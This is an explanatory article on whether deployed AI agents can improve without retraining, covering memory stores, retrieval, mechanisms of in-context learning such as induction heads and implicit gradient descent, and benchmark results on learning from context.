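# Can deployed AI agents become more capable by interacting, without retraining? What context and memory can and cannot do

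## What changes when a deployed AI agent learns?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. For example, it might search a set of files, read the results, change a line of code, run a test and continue until it submits its work. Firms use agents to repair software, answer questions about their data and deal with customers. An agent often works in one place for a long time, such as a single code repository, database or suite of office applications, and it would be more useful if it did its hundredth task there better than its first. Developers could try to achieve this by training the model further, but training is slow and expensive, and a deployed agent's model usually stays as it was on the day of release. The agent's behaviour can still change even if the model doesn't. The question is whether such a change makes the agent better in general or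 only more familiar with one place.

A language model is a neural network, made of a very large number of simple units joined by connections. Each connection carries a number called a *weight*. Transformer's explainer *Teaching AI to learn* describes how training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. Running the finished model to get output is called *inference*. Inference does not change the weights, even if a user praises an answer. When a chatbot appears to remember something about a user, the software has saved notes from earlier chats in a separate database and can look them up.

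At each step the model receives its instructions, the task, the steps so far and whatever the tools returned. Together these are its *context*, and the most it can take is the *context window*. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take roughly 2 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 25 novels according to Transformer. The software around the model, the *harness*, assembles the context, runs the actions the model picks and keeps files. Files or records that later sessions can read make up a *memory store*. *Retrieval* means selecting items from the store and placing them in the context.

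Over the past few years, developers have moved more and more of an agent's abilities out of the weights and into this surrounding software. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the shift and gives the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large code repository. Without this software, the model must keep the project's layout, its conventions and the state of the work in one fragile prompt. The same model can instead get the project's history from a memory store and the conventions from written procedures, while the harness puts the steps in order and checks the results.

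### Two routes from experience to behaviour

Write θ for the weights and c for the context. The agent's behaviour is then a *policy*,

π_θ(action | c),

which gives the probability of each possible action when a model with weights θ receives context c. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, draw the consequence: for a given model architecture, experience can influence later behaviour through c or through θ. Suppose an agent finds out on Monday that a repository's tests need a special setting. On Tuesday it can use that setting because a note about it stands in the context, or because training has shifted the weights so that the setting comes out without a note.

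Text in the context works on the next task and needs no training, but it takes up room that other experience could fill, and the model has to process it. A weight update takes up no room in the context, but it takes substantial resources to make, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, the model loses old abilities as new training overwrites them.

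Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, write learning of either kind as a single update. In slightly simplified notation it is

(θ, s, e) → (θ′, s′).

Here e is experience: the agent's actions, what came back from the tools, and any scores or feedback. The letter s stands for stored state, meaning everything the harness keeps outside the weights, from the running record of the current session to files that are months old. With frozen weights the update shrinks to

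(θ, s, e) → (θ, s′).

Anything such an agent gains from its work must be stored in s′. Because s′ can include revised instructions about what to save and how to check it, the way the agent learns can also change while its weights stay fixed.

How does a changed store alter the behaviour of an unchanged model? *Memento-Skills* (2026), by a group that signs itself the Memento-Team, describes an agent that keeps its procedures in files and rewrites them after failures, and it gives a formula. With x for the situation in front of the agent and m for one item in the store,

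π(action | x, s) = Σ_m μ(m | x, s) · p_θ(action | x, m).

μ is the probability that the retrieval rule picks item m, and p_θ describes what the frozen model does once that item is in its context. Suppose the model writes a correct database query 90% of the time when it has the right note and 30% of the time when it has some other note. If retrieval finds the right note half the time, the agent succeeds in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of cases. If retrieval improves and finds the right note nine times in ten, the agent succeeds in 84% of cases. A clearer note might also raise the model's 90% success rate. Neither change alters what the frozen model does with a given note in a given situation.

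Whether any of this counts as learning depends partly on the definition. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and compares a deployed model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Zhao and colleagues also count updates to the harness's stored state when these serve to improve later work. The broader definition is more practical because people who deploy an agent care whether its work improves, which has to be measured, while the narrow one rules out learning without retraining whatever the measurements show.

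The distinction between θ and s is also not always clear. *Memento-Skills* leaves the language model frozen but trains a separate retrieval model to choose among the stored procedures, so some weights do change. Zhao and colleagues count such helper components as part of s and use θ only for the language model's own weights.

### Four places where a change can sit

| Where the change sits | How long it lasts | Who benefits |
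|---|---|---|
| The current context | Until the session ends, or until the harness drops the text to make room | The agent in that session |
| One agent's memory store | Until someone deletes or overwrites the entry | Later sessions of the same agent |
| A store or message channel that several agents share | A stored entry lasts until deletion; a message lasts as long as its recipients keep it | Every agent with access |
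| The weights | Until a later update changes them again | Every deployment that runs the updated weights |

An agent can learn quickly from its current context, but it can also lose what it learned. An error message at one step can change what the agent does at the next. This is the simplest case of *in-context learning*, a change in behaviour that comes from examples, feedback or information in the context while the weights stay fixed. In a long session, the context window fills up and the harness cuts or summarises older text, so the agent may lose the lesson before the session ends.

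A memory store survives the session, but an entry affects behaviour only when retrieval puts it back into the context. Because the context window is limited, only part of a large store can be in use at once. Stores hold raw records, short lessons, or *skills*, which are procedures written as instructions or code that an agent can load for a task. Some harnesses also correct, merge or summarise entries between sessions, a step known as *consolidation*.

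When several agents read from one store or send each other messages, one agent's discovery or mistake can spread to all of them. Zhou and colleagues describe the protocols that make such exchanges dependable. These are machine-readable rules for finding other agents and tools, handing over work and granting permissions. Neither the exchanges nor the protocols require changes to the model weights.

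Who benefits from a weight update depends on which copy of the model changes. When a developer updates the base model, every customer who runs the new version gets the change. Mirtaheri and colleagues study a narrower case, in which the weights adapt during use for one deployment and the base model stays the same for everyone else.

Changes in the agent also need to be distinguished from changes in the environment it works on. If an agent repairs a fault on Monday, Tuesday's work may go faster simply because the fault is gone. Zhao and colleagues explicitly treat a record in an office application as part of the environment, and a summary that the harness retrieves into the context as part of the agent. The distinction is harder to make when an agent can leave a script in a folder that it will see again, but a script that the agent saves for reuse is a skill, wherever it is stored.

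### What "more capable" should mean

An agent that finishes its twentieth task faster than its first has improved in some sense. Three tests help to say in which.

*Persistence* asks whether the gain outlives the session. The check is simple enough: end the session, start another, and measure again.

*Transfer* is the degree to which a gain helps on tasks unlike those that produced it. In *Memento-Skills*, which tested on two collections of hard questions for AI systems, transfer between tasks was strongest where the stored skills matched the subject areas of the questions. A *local adaptation* is an improvement confined to the environment or family of tasks where the agent gathered its experience. A *lasting capability gain* is an improvement that persists across sessions and also carries over to unlike tasks.

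An agent gains *reach* when it solves tasks that repeated fresh attempts did not. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave the model Qwen3.5-9B a series of faults to repair in xarray, a Python library. The agent repaired one fault, in the decoding of signed bytes, in 2 of 16 attempts with nothing retained from earlier tasks, and in 12 of 16 with records of its earlier work in the context. This is a large and useful improvement in reliability, but not in reach, because fresh attempts had already produced two solutions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 88% for p = 2/16 and k = 16. A claim about reach therefore has to state the number of attempts, since with enough of them any p above zero makes at least one success nearly certain. Someone must also be able to identify the attempt that worked, which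 is easy for software with a test suite but impossible for a five-year sales forecast on the day it is made.

All three tests need a comparison, usually with a *stateless baseline*, in which the same agent does the same tasks with nothing carried over between them. The agent still has its context within each task, but the harness discards it when the task ends. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using this baseline. Tasks vary in difficulty, so scores can rise because the later ones are easier. A strong model can also score well throughout without learning anything. Comparing the agent's run with the stateless run task by task removes both effects.

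The timing of scoring also matters. Mirtaheri and colleagues score the agent on each task before adding that experience to its context or using it to update its weights. Otherwise, an agent could earn credit for a second try at a problem it had just seen.

Many published scores lack such a baseline. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 combinations of harness and model on a fixed sequence of tasks with 600 levels in total, keeping the weights frozen and carrying stored state from one task to the next. The best combination completed 47.67% of the levels. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine how much of that result came from the stored state without a matched run that resets the harness before each task.

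Tests of recall do not show whether memory helps an agent do its job. Microsoft's *An open-source benchmark that measures what memory does for AI agents* gives the example of customer support. Fetching a name from 50 turns ago shows that retrieval works, but support agents tend to fail because they skip a policy check or misuse a tool, and remembering names does not prevent those errors.

### One agent and one database

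A task from Asawa and colleagues shows how the tests can give different results. An agent has to answer 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews without a description of the tables. The database is deliberately awkward in ways that real ones are. Column names are terse, such as prc for price, ts for the time of a review, and vrf for whether the purchase was verified. The reviews of electronics are in a table called g2_reviews. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two product groups. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0.

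Suppose the agent keeps notes in a memory store, which is empty on question 1. The agent's weights already give it the query language, the habit of listing the tables first, and a fair guess that prc is short for price. They cannot supply the fact that g2 stands for electronics, because the designers chose that label for this database. The agent has to run queries to find that out, and it may well report an average price that is a hundred times too high.

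By question 20, the notes can cover all of this. If the question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics, the notes contain the table, the column and its coding, so the agent needs only one query and scores 0.93 points. An agent without notes needs two or three queries to rediscover the same facts, and scores 0.87 or 0.80. The model's weights are exactly the same as they were on question 1.

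This hardly extends the agent's reach, since a fresh agent can find the right table well within 15 queries. It could extend reach on a question that draws on many tables, if no fresh attempt could gather the facts within the budget. That advantage might disappear if the budget were raised to 100 queries.

After question 20, the designers add a column of updated prices, prc_v2, to the electronics table and leave the old column in place. A query based on the old note still runs but returns an outdated number, so the note no longer improves the agent's performance even though it is still stored.

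If someone then wipes the store and starts a new session, the agent is back where it was on question 1 and has to discover the meaning of g2 again. So the improvement was in the store. If a developer had trained the weights on the first 20 transcripts, wiping the store would not have removed that training. If the notes had been only in the context of a running session, the agent would have lost them when the session ended.

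Suppose instead that the agent keeps its store but moves to a different database, such as a hospital's billing records. The note about g2 is useless there, and the note about cents does harm if the agent retrieves it and divides every bill by a hundred. A procedure might carry over, such as checking the units in each table before adding anything up and looking for a newer version of a column before relying on the old one. If a skill like that saves queries or prevents errors on the hospital's data, the agent has passed a modest test of transfer. But a good model may already take these precautions because of what is in its weights. The stateless baseline would then take them too, and the stored skill would add no measurable benefit.

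## How can a model learn from its context while its weights stay fixed?

An agent with a note in its context that g2 means electronics writes a different database query from an agent without the note, even though both use the same weights. The difference must arise while the model processes the text. How this happens is not settled, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) call the mechanisms of in-context learning "still largely unknown" in *Learning without training*. Researchers have proposed four main accounts, which are partly compatible, but most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than those that run today's agents.

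### What attention does

Large language models are *transformers*, neural networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer changes that vector in two steps. First, *attention* brings in information from other tokens. Then a small network called an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately.

In the attention step, the model multiplies every token's vector by three matrices to get a *query* q, a *key* k and a *value* v. To update token j, it compares q_j with the key of each token i, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and adds the values in those proportions:

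e_j ← e_j + P · Σ_i a_ij v_i, where a_ij = exp(q_j · k_i) / Σ_m exp(q_j · k_m).

Here e_j is the token's vector and P is another matrix. The *softmax* function produces the shares a_ij. A layer runs several such operations in parallel, and each is called an *attention head*.

Training sets the matrices, but the model computes the shares from the text it receives. Adding one line to the context can therefore change which information reaches which token.

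### Copying what came before

The simplest thing a model can do with its context is repeat it. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first head adds to each token's vector some information about the token before it. The second, the *induction head*, can then find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next. This works whatever A and B are, so it also covers labels that did not appear in training, such as g2.

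One example is the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name Dursley recurs. The tokenizer splits "Dursleys" so that "leys" is the last token. After the first occurrence, the vector for "leys" contains information about the letters before it, so when those letters appear again, the induction head gives "leys" a large share of its attention and raises its probability. The same mechanism causes mistakes. When "Mrs Potter" first appears, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", a model with induction heads predicts "Potter" less well than it did before those heads formed.

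Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage jumped early in training from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the right token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, showed neither change. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could also use the previous token's key, one-layer models improved as well.

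The strongest evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning comes from removing heads from trained models. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to about 13 billion parameters (weights), and they describe their evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

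They found heads in a large model that copied literal sequences and also matched items that were similar but not identical. One matched words across English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. On problems like this, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same pairing. Copying by category is much more useful than copying by exact match, but we can't tell from a few hand-picked heads how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

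Later experiments confirm that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but make it less likely that they fully explain it. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work by Crosbie and Shutova in which disabling the strongest induction heads significantly worsened performance on language tasks and abstract patterns. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a similar test on eight small open models, comparing the effect of disabling the top induction head with that of disabling the MLP in the same layer. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, disabling the head lowered a score for in-context copying by 1.41, while disabling the MLP lowered it by 2.16. Across the eight models, those with stronger induction heads tended to show more in-context learning, but the correlation of 0.57 was not statistically significant.

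*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), which covers models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, distinguishes induction heads from *function-vector heads*, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task that the examples illustrate. The two mechanisms are correlated but distinct.

There is also a theoretical reason why copying could work on text that never repeats exactly. Attention spreads over many tokens, so an induction head can blend several partial matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) relates this to older language models that counted which word had followed the last few words, and used shorter sequences when the longer one was rare.

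### Recognising a task from training

Copying cannot explain every case. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give GPT-3 the text "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish", which is not in the prompt. The model must have learned Curie's nationality in training, and the examples only indicate that the next word should be a nationality.

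On this account, a model learns in training that each document follows some hidden *concept*, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. When it reads a prompt, it works out which concept fits and predicts accordingly:

p(output | prompt) = Σ_concept p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt).

Xie and colleagues use an integral because there may be infinitely many concepts, but suppose that only two are possible: a name followed by a nationality, and a name followed by an occupation. Suppose also that the model starts with a 20% probability for nationality, and that each example is ten times as likely under nationality as under occupation. The first example raises the odds of nationality from 1:4 to 10:4, or 71%, and the second raises them to 100:4, or 96%. The examples change only the probability the model gives each concept, not what it knows about nationalities and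 occupations.

Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples such a model makes the best possible prediction, under fairly strong assumptions. They assume that training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each, and that the language model has learned the distribution of these documents perfectly. The concept behind the prompt must be one of those that generated the training documents. Each example must also carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the confusion caused by unnatural jumps between examples, because real biographies do not go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi".

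Experiments to test the theory used transformers of 29 to 115 million parameters, trained on about 10 million tokens of an artificial language with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. With the smallest vocabulary and 64 examples, it was 60% for a 4-layer model and 85% for a 16-layer one. Rearranging the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40%.

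In two of their other tests, in-context learning broke down. Models trained on text from a single concept did not improve with more examples in their prompts, so the mixture of concepts in training was necessary. In-context learning also failed when the prompts followed concepts that had not appeared in training. If large language models worked strictly like this, context could help an agent choose among tasks it already knew how to do but could not teach it a new kind of task.

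The evidence from larger models is less clear. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that replacing the answers in a prompt's examples with random ones did not dramatically reduce performance. This fits the Bayesian account well, since the examples can identify the task even when their answers are wrong. But Dherin and colleagues also cite later work by Wei and colleagues, in which larger models began to learn from examples with switched answers. A model that does this is taking from the context a mapping that contradicts what it learned in training.

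Another objection is that language models may not update their probabilities consistently. A Bayesian reasoner who gives rain a 70% chance today should expect, averaged over everything she might learn overnight, to give it 70% tomorrow. If she expected to say 80%, she should say 80% already. Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated it on several synthetic and toy tasks, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general. *From Drift to Coherence* proposes a way to stabilise a model's predictions so that the property holds, which suggests that it does not reliably hold otherwise.

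The Bayesian account is still a reasonable approximation of how examples help a model identify a task, though it doesn't cover which parts of the network are responsible. Theorists have relaxed some of Xie and colleagues' assumptions, as *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian model for practical, large-scale settings.

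### Attention as a step of gradient descent

A model can also infer a numerical rule from a few pairs of inputs and outputs, even if the rule is new to it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that attention does this by imitating *gradient descent*, the usual method of training. Gradient descent computes how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

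Take a linear model that predicts w · x for an input x, where w holds its weights. For examples x_i with correct answers y_i, the error (or *loss*) is

L(w) = ½ Σ_i (w · x_i − y_i)².

One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

w_new = w − η Σ_i (w · x_i − y_i) x_i.

With w = 0 and η = 1 this simplifies to w_new = Σ_i y_i x_i, and the prediction for a new input x becomes

w_new · x = Σ_i y_i (x_i · x).

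The right-hand side has the form of attention without the softmax. The new input x is the query, the example inputs x_i are the keys, and the answers y_i are the values. An attention layer can therefore return the prediction a linear model would make after one training step, without storing that model's weights.

Suppose the context contains two examples, (1,0) → 2 and (0,1) → 3, and the query is (1,1). Starting from w = 0, the step gives w_new = 2·(1,0) + 3·(0,1) = (2,3), so the prediction is 2 + 3 = 5. Attention without a softmax gives the same answer, because the query has a dot product of 1 with each example input and the sum is 2·1 + 3·1 = 5. Copying an answer from the context could only have returned 2 or 3. A softmax would weight each example by one half and return 2.5, unless a later matrix rescaled the result, so the exact argument leaves the softmax out.

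The only linear rule that fits both examples, twice the first number plus three times the second, also gives 5. One step finds this rule because the example inputs are *orthonormal*, meaning that each has length 1 and they are at right angles, so correcting the error on one does not change the prediction for the other. If the true rule is w*, one step from zero gives (Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ) w*, which equals w* because the matrix in brackets is the identity for these inputs.

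If the second example is changed to (1,1) → 5, the same rule still fits both examples. But the step now gives 2·(1,0) + 5·(1,1) = (7,5), which predicts 12 at (1,1), where the context gives 5. No other step size can recover the rule (2,3), because (7,5) points in a different direction. Taking several smaller steps helps. With a step size of 0.5, the predictions at (1,1) after one, two and three steps are 6, 4.25 and 4.875. In a transformer, additional layers can perform the additional steps.

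Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether an attention layer that could perform a step of gradient descent would learn to do so in training. They trained a single attention layer, without the softmax, on random linear problems with ten input numbers and ten examples each. They compared it with a layer whose weights they had set by hand to perform one gradient step. The two layers made almost identical predictions, and after a correction for scale, a layer with the average of their weights performed equally well. When the inputs went beyond the range used in training, the trained and hand-set layers got worse in the same way.

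Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent, and their behaviour matched a variant that also transforms the input data at each step. The match was still good but less close when the softmax and other standard components were restored. When a two-layer model received inputs and answers as separate tokens, as in ordinary text, the first layer seemed to copy each answer next to its input, and the second then performed the gradient step.

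These results cover only small transformers and simple regression problems, as von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge. Later theory has made them more precise. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Ahn and colleagues that, for linear regression, the best possible transformer of this simple kind performs one *preconditioned* gradient step, meaning it first multiplies the gradient by a suitable matrix. Dai and colleagues, whose 2023 work Dherin and colleagues discuss, ran experiments on large GPT models and language tasks and also concluded that in-context learning acts like implicit fine-tuning, but their mathematics still relied on attention without the softmax.

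An agent's context often contains earlier attempts and some indication of how well they went, but rarely pairs of inputs and correct answers. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) extends the theory to scored attempts. It gives matrices for which the attention between the query and an earlier response is proportional to that response's score, so better attempts have more influence. This proves that attention can learn from scored feedback in principle, but because the matrices are set by hand, it is not evidence that a trained agent does so.

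### Context as a temporary change to a layer's weights

Dherin and colleagues start from a more general question: what change to the weights would have had the same effect as the context? Write A(C, x) for the output of attention at token x when the context C is present, and A(x) for the output without it. The MLP first multiplies this output by a matrix W, then adds a vector b and applies its remaining operations f. The whole block computes

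T_W(C, x) = f(W · A(C, x) + b).

Let δ = A(C, x) − A(x) be the difference that the context makes. Then

T_W(C, x) = T_{W+ΔW}(x), with ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

With ΔW added to W, the block gives exactly the same output without the context as the original block gives with it. This is because multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives Wδ, so (W + ΔW) · A(x) = W · A(x) + Wδ = W · A(C, x).

For example, let W = (1,2), A(x) = (1,0) and A(C, x) = (1,1). The first step of the MLP yields 1 + 2 = 3 with the context and 1 without it. The difference δ between A(C, x) and A(x) is (0,1), so Wδ = 2 and ΔW = (2,0). Multiplying the changed matrix (3,2) by (1,0) gives 3, the same result as with the context.

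ΔW is the product of one column and one row, so it is a *rank-one* change, the simplest kind a matrix can undergo. Other matrices would produce the same output, but ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries.

The theorem assumes only that A(x) is not zero and that the output of attention feeds into a network that begins with an ordinary matrix multiplication. The attention can include the softmax, and the prompt can be any text. Real transformers also have *skip connections*, which carry a vector past a layer and then add it back. Dherin and colleagues derive a version for these that also changes a bias vector, and they extend it to a stack of layers.

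But the equation also holds for an untrained network with random weights, which makes no sensible use of its context, so the equation alone doesn't explain how a model learns from context. Dherin and colleagues also show that the effect of adding tokens one by one can be written as a series of gradient steps, but they concede that this form is partly a matter of algebra, since any series of additions can be written that way. Whether the changes amount to useful learning depends on the weights that training produced.

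Their experiments address this on toy problems. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with context matched those with changed weights to about one part in a million. They also fine-tuned the MLP weights of one copy of a trained model on the same examples that another copy received as context. The error fell similarly in both copies, and the real and implicit weight changes pointed in similar directions. For attention without the softmax and with specially chosen weights, the implicit change is exactly one gradient step, as in the example with the answer 5.

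Two later papers extend the mathematics. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers more positions in the text and more layers, and the equivalent weight change still has rank one. It leaves models trained on language to future work and considers generating only one token, whereas an agent may generate thousands in a session. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), which shares authors with *Learning without training*, proves that an exactly equivalent weight change also exists for a block modelled on Google's Gemma models.

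The implicit change is different for every token, unlike a small fine-tuning update. In the example with small numbers, a second token x′ could have A(x′) = (0,1). The original W and the changed matrix (3,2) both give 2 for x′, so the change computed for x has no effect on x′, which needs its own change.

Dherin and colleagues tried to combine these separate changes into one fixed matrix that would replace the context for any query. In a one-layer model trained on linear regression, the approximation improved as they fitted the matrix to more queries, up to 100, and it then also worked on held-out queries. Permanently adding such a matrix to the weights would be a form of retraining, similar to *test-time training*, which updates weights during use.

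### Why the change disappears with the context

ΔW describes the context's effect on one pass through the network. It is never written into the model, so the stored W does not change. When the context is removed, A(C, x) becomes A(x), so δ and ΔW are both zero.

The other accounts lead to the same conclusion. Once the context is cleared, an induction head has no earlier occurrence to copy from, and the probability of the nationality concept goes back to 20%. The sum Σ_i y_i (x_i · x) has no terms left, so the prediction at (1,1) falls from 5 to 0. If the harness drops only the example (0,1) → 3 to make room, the prediction falls to 2, and the model keeps no record of the earlier, better prediction.

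Many systems store the keys and values they have already computed so that the model does not have to process the same text again at every step. This *KV cache* is only the context in another form. It can make a long session look as if the model itself had changed, but its effect ends when the system deletes it.

The mechanisms a model uses to learn from its context form during training and are stored in its weights, so they last from one context to the next. One such mechanism is the induction head. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the training time needed for an induction head to form grows with the square of the context length (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*). If the weights are frozen after deployment, these mechanisms don't change, so an agent on its hundredth task is no better at learning from a given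 context than it was on its first.

If the harness later restores exactly the same context from a memory store, the model repeats the same computation. If it restores a summary instead, the computation changes, and the result depends on what the summary kept. A note reading "twice the first number plus three times the second" could replace both examples and still lead to 5 if the model can follow the instruction, but "solved two regression problems" could not, because it omits the rule.

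## What can a model not learn from its context?

A note in an agent's context helps only if the model can use it. That depends on what the model was trained on, how unfamiliar the note's content is, how much other text surrounds it and how much computation the task requires. Each factor limits what context can do, but some of these limits are much firmer than others.

### Does context teach a new ability or select an old one?

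In experiments by Xie and colleagues, small transformers failed on concepts that were missing from their training. They had trained on at most five concepts, which did little to push them toward a general method. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks to see when a general method would appear. Each task was a linear rule with eight inputs. A sequence held 16 noisy examples of one rule, and the transformer predicted each answer from the examples before it. It trained repeatedly on the same M rules and was then tested on new ones.

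A model could do well in training by keeping a list of the M rules and averaging them, with more weight on those that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w⁽ⁱ⁾, where p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · x_j)² / 2σ²).

Here w⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th training rule and σ² is the variance of the noise. *Ridge regression* needs no list and computes a rule directly from the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y holds the answers and I is the identity matrix.

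Suppose there is only one input, the training rules are "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and σ² is 0.25. The context contains an example of a new rule, "multiply by 5", with input 1 and output 5. The list method puts nearly all its weight on 3, and more examples cannot raise its estimate above 3. Ridge regression estimates the multiplier as 5/1.25 = 4 after one example and 20/4.25, or about 4.7, after four identical ones.

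With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the list method, predicting very well on old rules and poorly on new ones. With more rules, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, more training data on the same rules made the transformer more like the list method, and above it, more data made it more like ridge regression. The list method gives the best possible predictions on the training rules, so the transformer learned the general method only by doing slightly worse than the optimum on its training objective. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in *kernels*, a simpler kind of learning method. As their training data grows, kernels first learn the average training rule, then approximate the general solution, and finally memorise the individual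 rules.

Context can therefore teach a model a rule that was absent from its training, but the new rules in the experiment above were all linear. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested functions outside the families used in training. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves, and it could then fit either from a few examples. When the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were reasonable if one dominated and erratic if both contributed substantially. Its accuracy also fell sharply on waves with frequencies that were very rare in training.

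Theoretical work supports this. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) prove that a frozen model trained on a mixture of hidden tasks can efficiently pick up any of them from examples, which they describe as "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Adding more unusual tasks to the training data may not fully solve this. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that giving rare tasks more weight helps a model select the right task when conditions change, but makes it generalise worse if training data is limited.

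Large language models train on far more than lines and waves. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four of them (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine artificial tasks, such as finding a pattern in a string, checking a route through a maze and tracking the balance in a vending machine. The prompts contained up to 100 examples, and average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100, many more than the handful people usually provide. With enough examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference, so the models must have been working out the task from the examples.

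The models' gains from examples in the prompt were often fragile. Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples, especially when the prompt told the model to reason in steps. Accuracy also varied widely between closely related tasks. The best average accuracy was 83% for checking a vending machine's final balance, but only 16% for computing it. Simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average performance in half of the tasks, but the comparison is hardly fair because those methods were trained on 2,000 items. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real learning, but that it relies too heavily on statistical regularities in the prompt. The results are a poor guide to current agents because all four models are old and the tests left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

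*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu et al., 2025) also takes a middle position, concluding that in-context learning goes beyond memorised training text but is not an independent symbolic algorithm. This seems right, and it means that context can both teach and select. In the example with one input, training supplied the method of fitting a line, and the context supplied the number 5. Similarly, the note about g2 adds a fact, while the model's knowledge of the query language comes from its weights. The evidence that context alone can supply a new method is much weaker.

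### New knowledge supplied only in the context

Real work often depends on material that no model has seen, such as a new product manual or a firm's internal rules. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply such material when the prompt contains everything they need. CL stands for "context learning", and the benchmark is separate from Continual Learning Bench (Asawa and colleagues), which measures whether a system improves as it works through 301 tasks in six sequences.

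Experts wrote 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented material (such as the laws and court precedents of a fictional country), altered existing material, or chose obscure and very recent sources. Inputs average 10,400 tokens. Each task has 16.6 yes-or-no requirements on average and counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1 grades the answers.

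Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. In a control test without the contexts, the success rate was below 1%, so nearly all the successes depended on the contexts. This is good evidence that models can gain new knowledge from context, but also evidence that they use it unreliably.

In one task, Gemini 3 Pro was given the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind, and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the compulsory request for airspace, and it never filled in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements.

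Errors like these were typical. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures, misused something in it in 62%, and broke a format instruction in 35% (one answer can have several faults). More reasoning raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Models did worst, averaging about 12%, when they had to work out a law from data or predict how a simulated system would behave. They did much better at looking up and applying explicit regulations, where every model solved more than 29% of the tasks.

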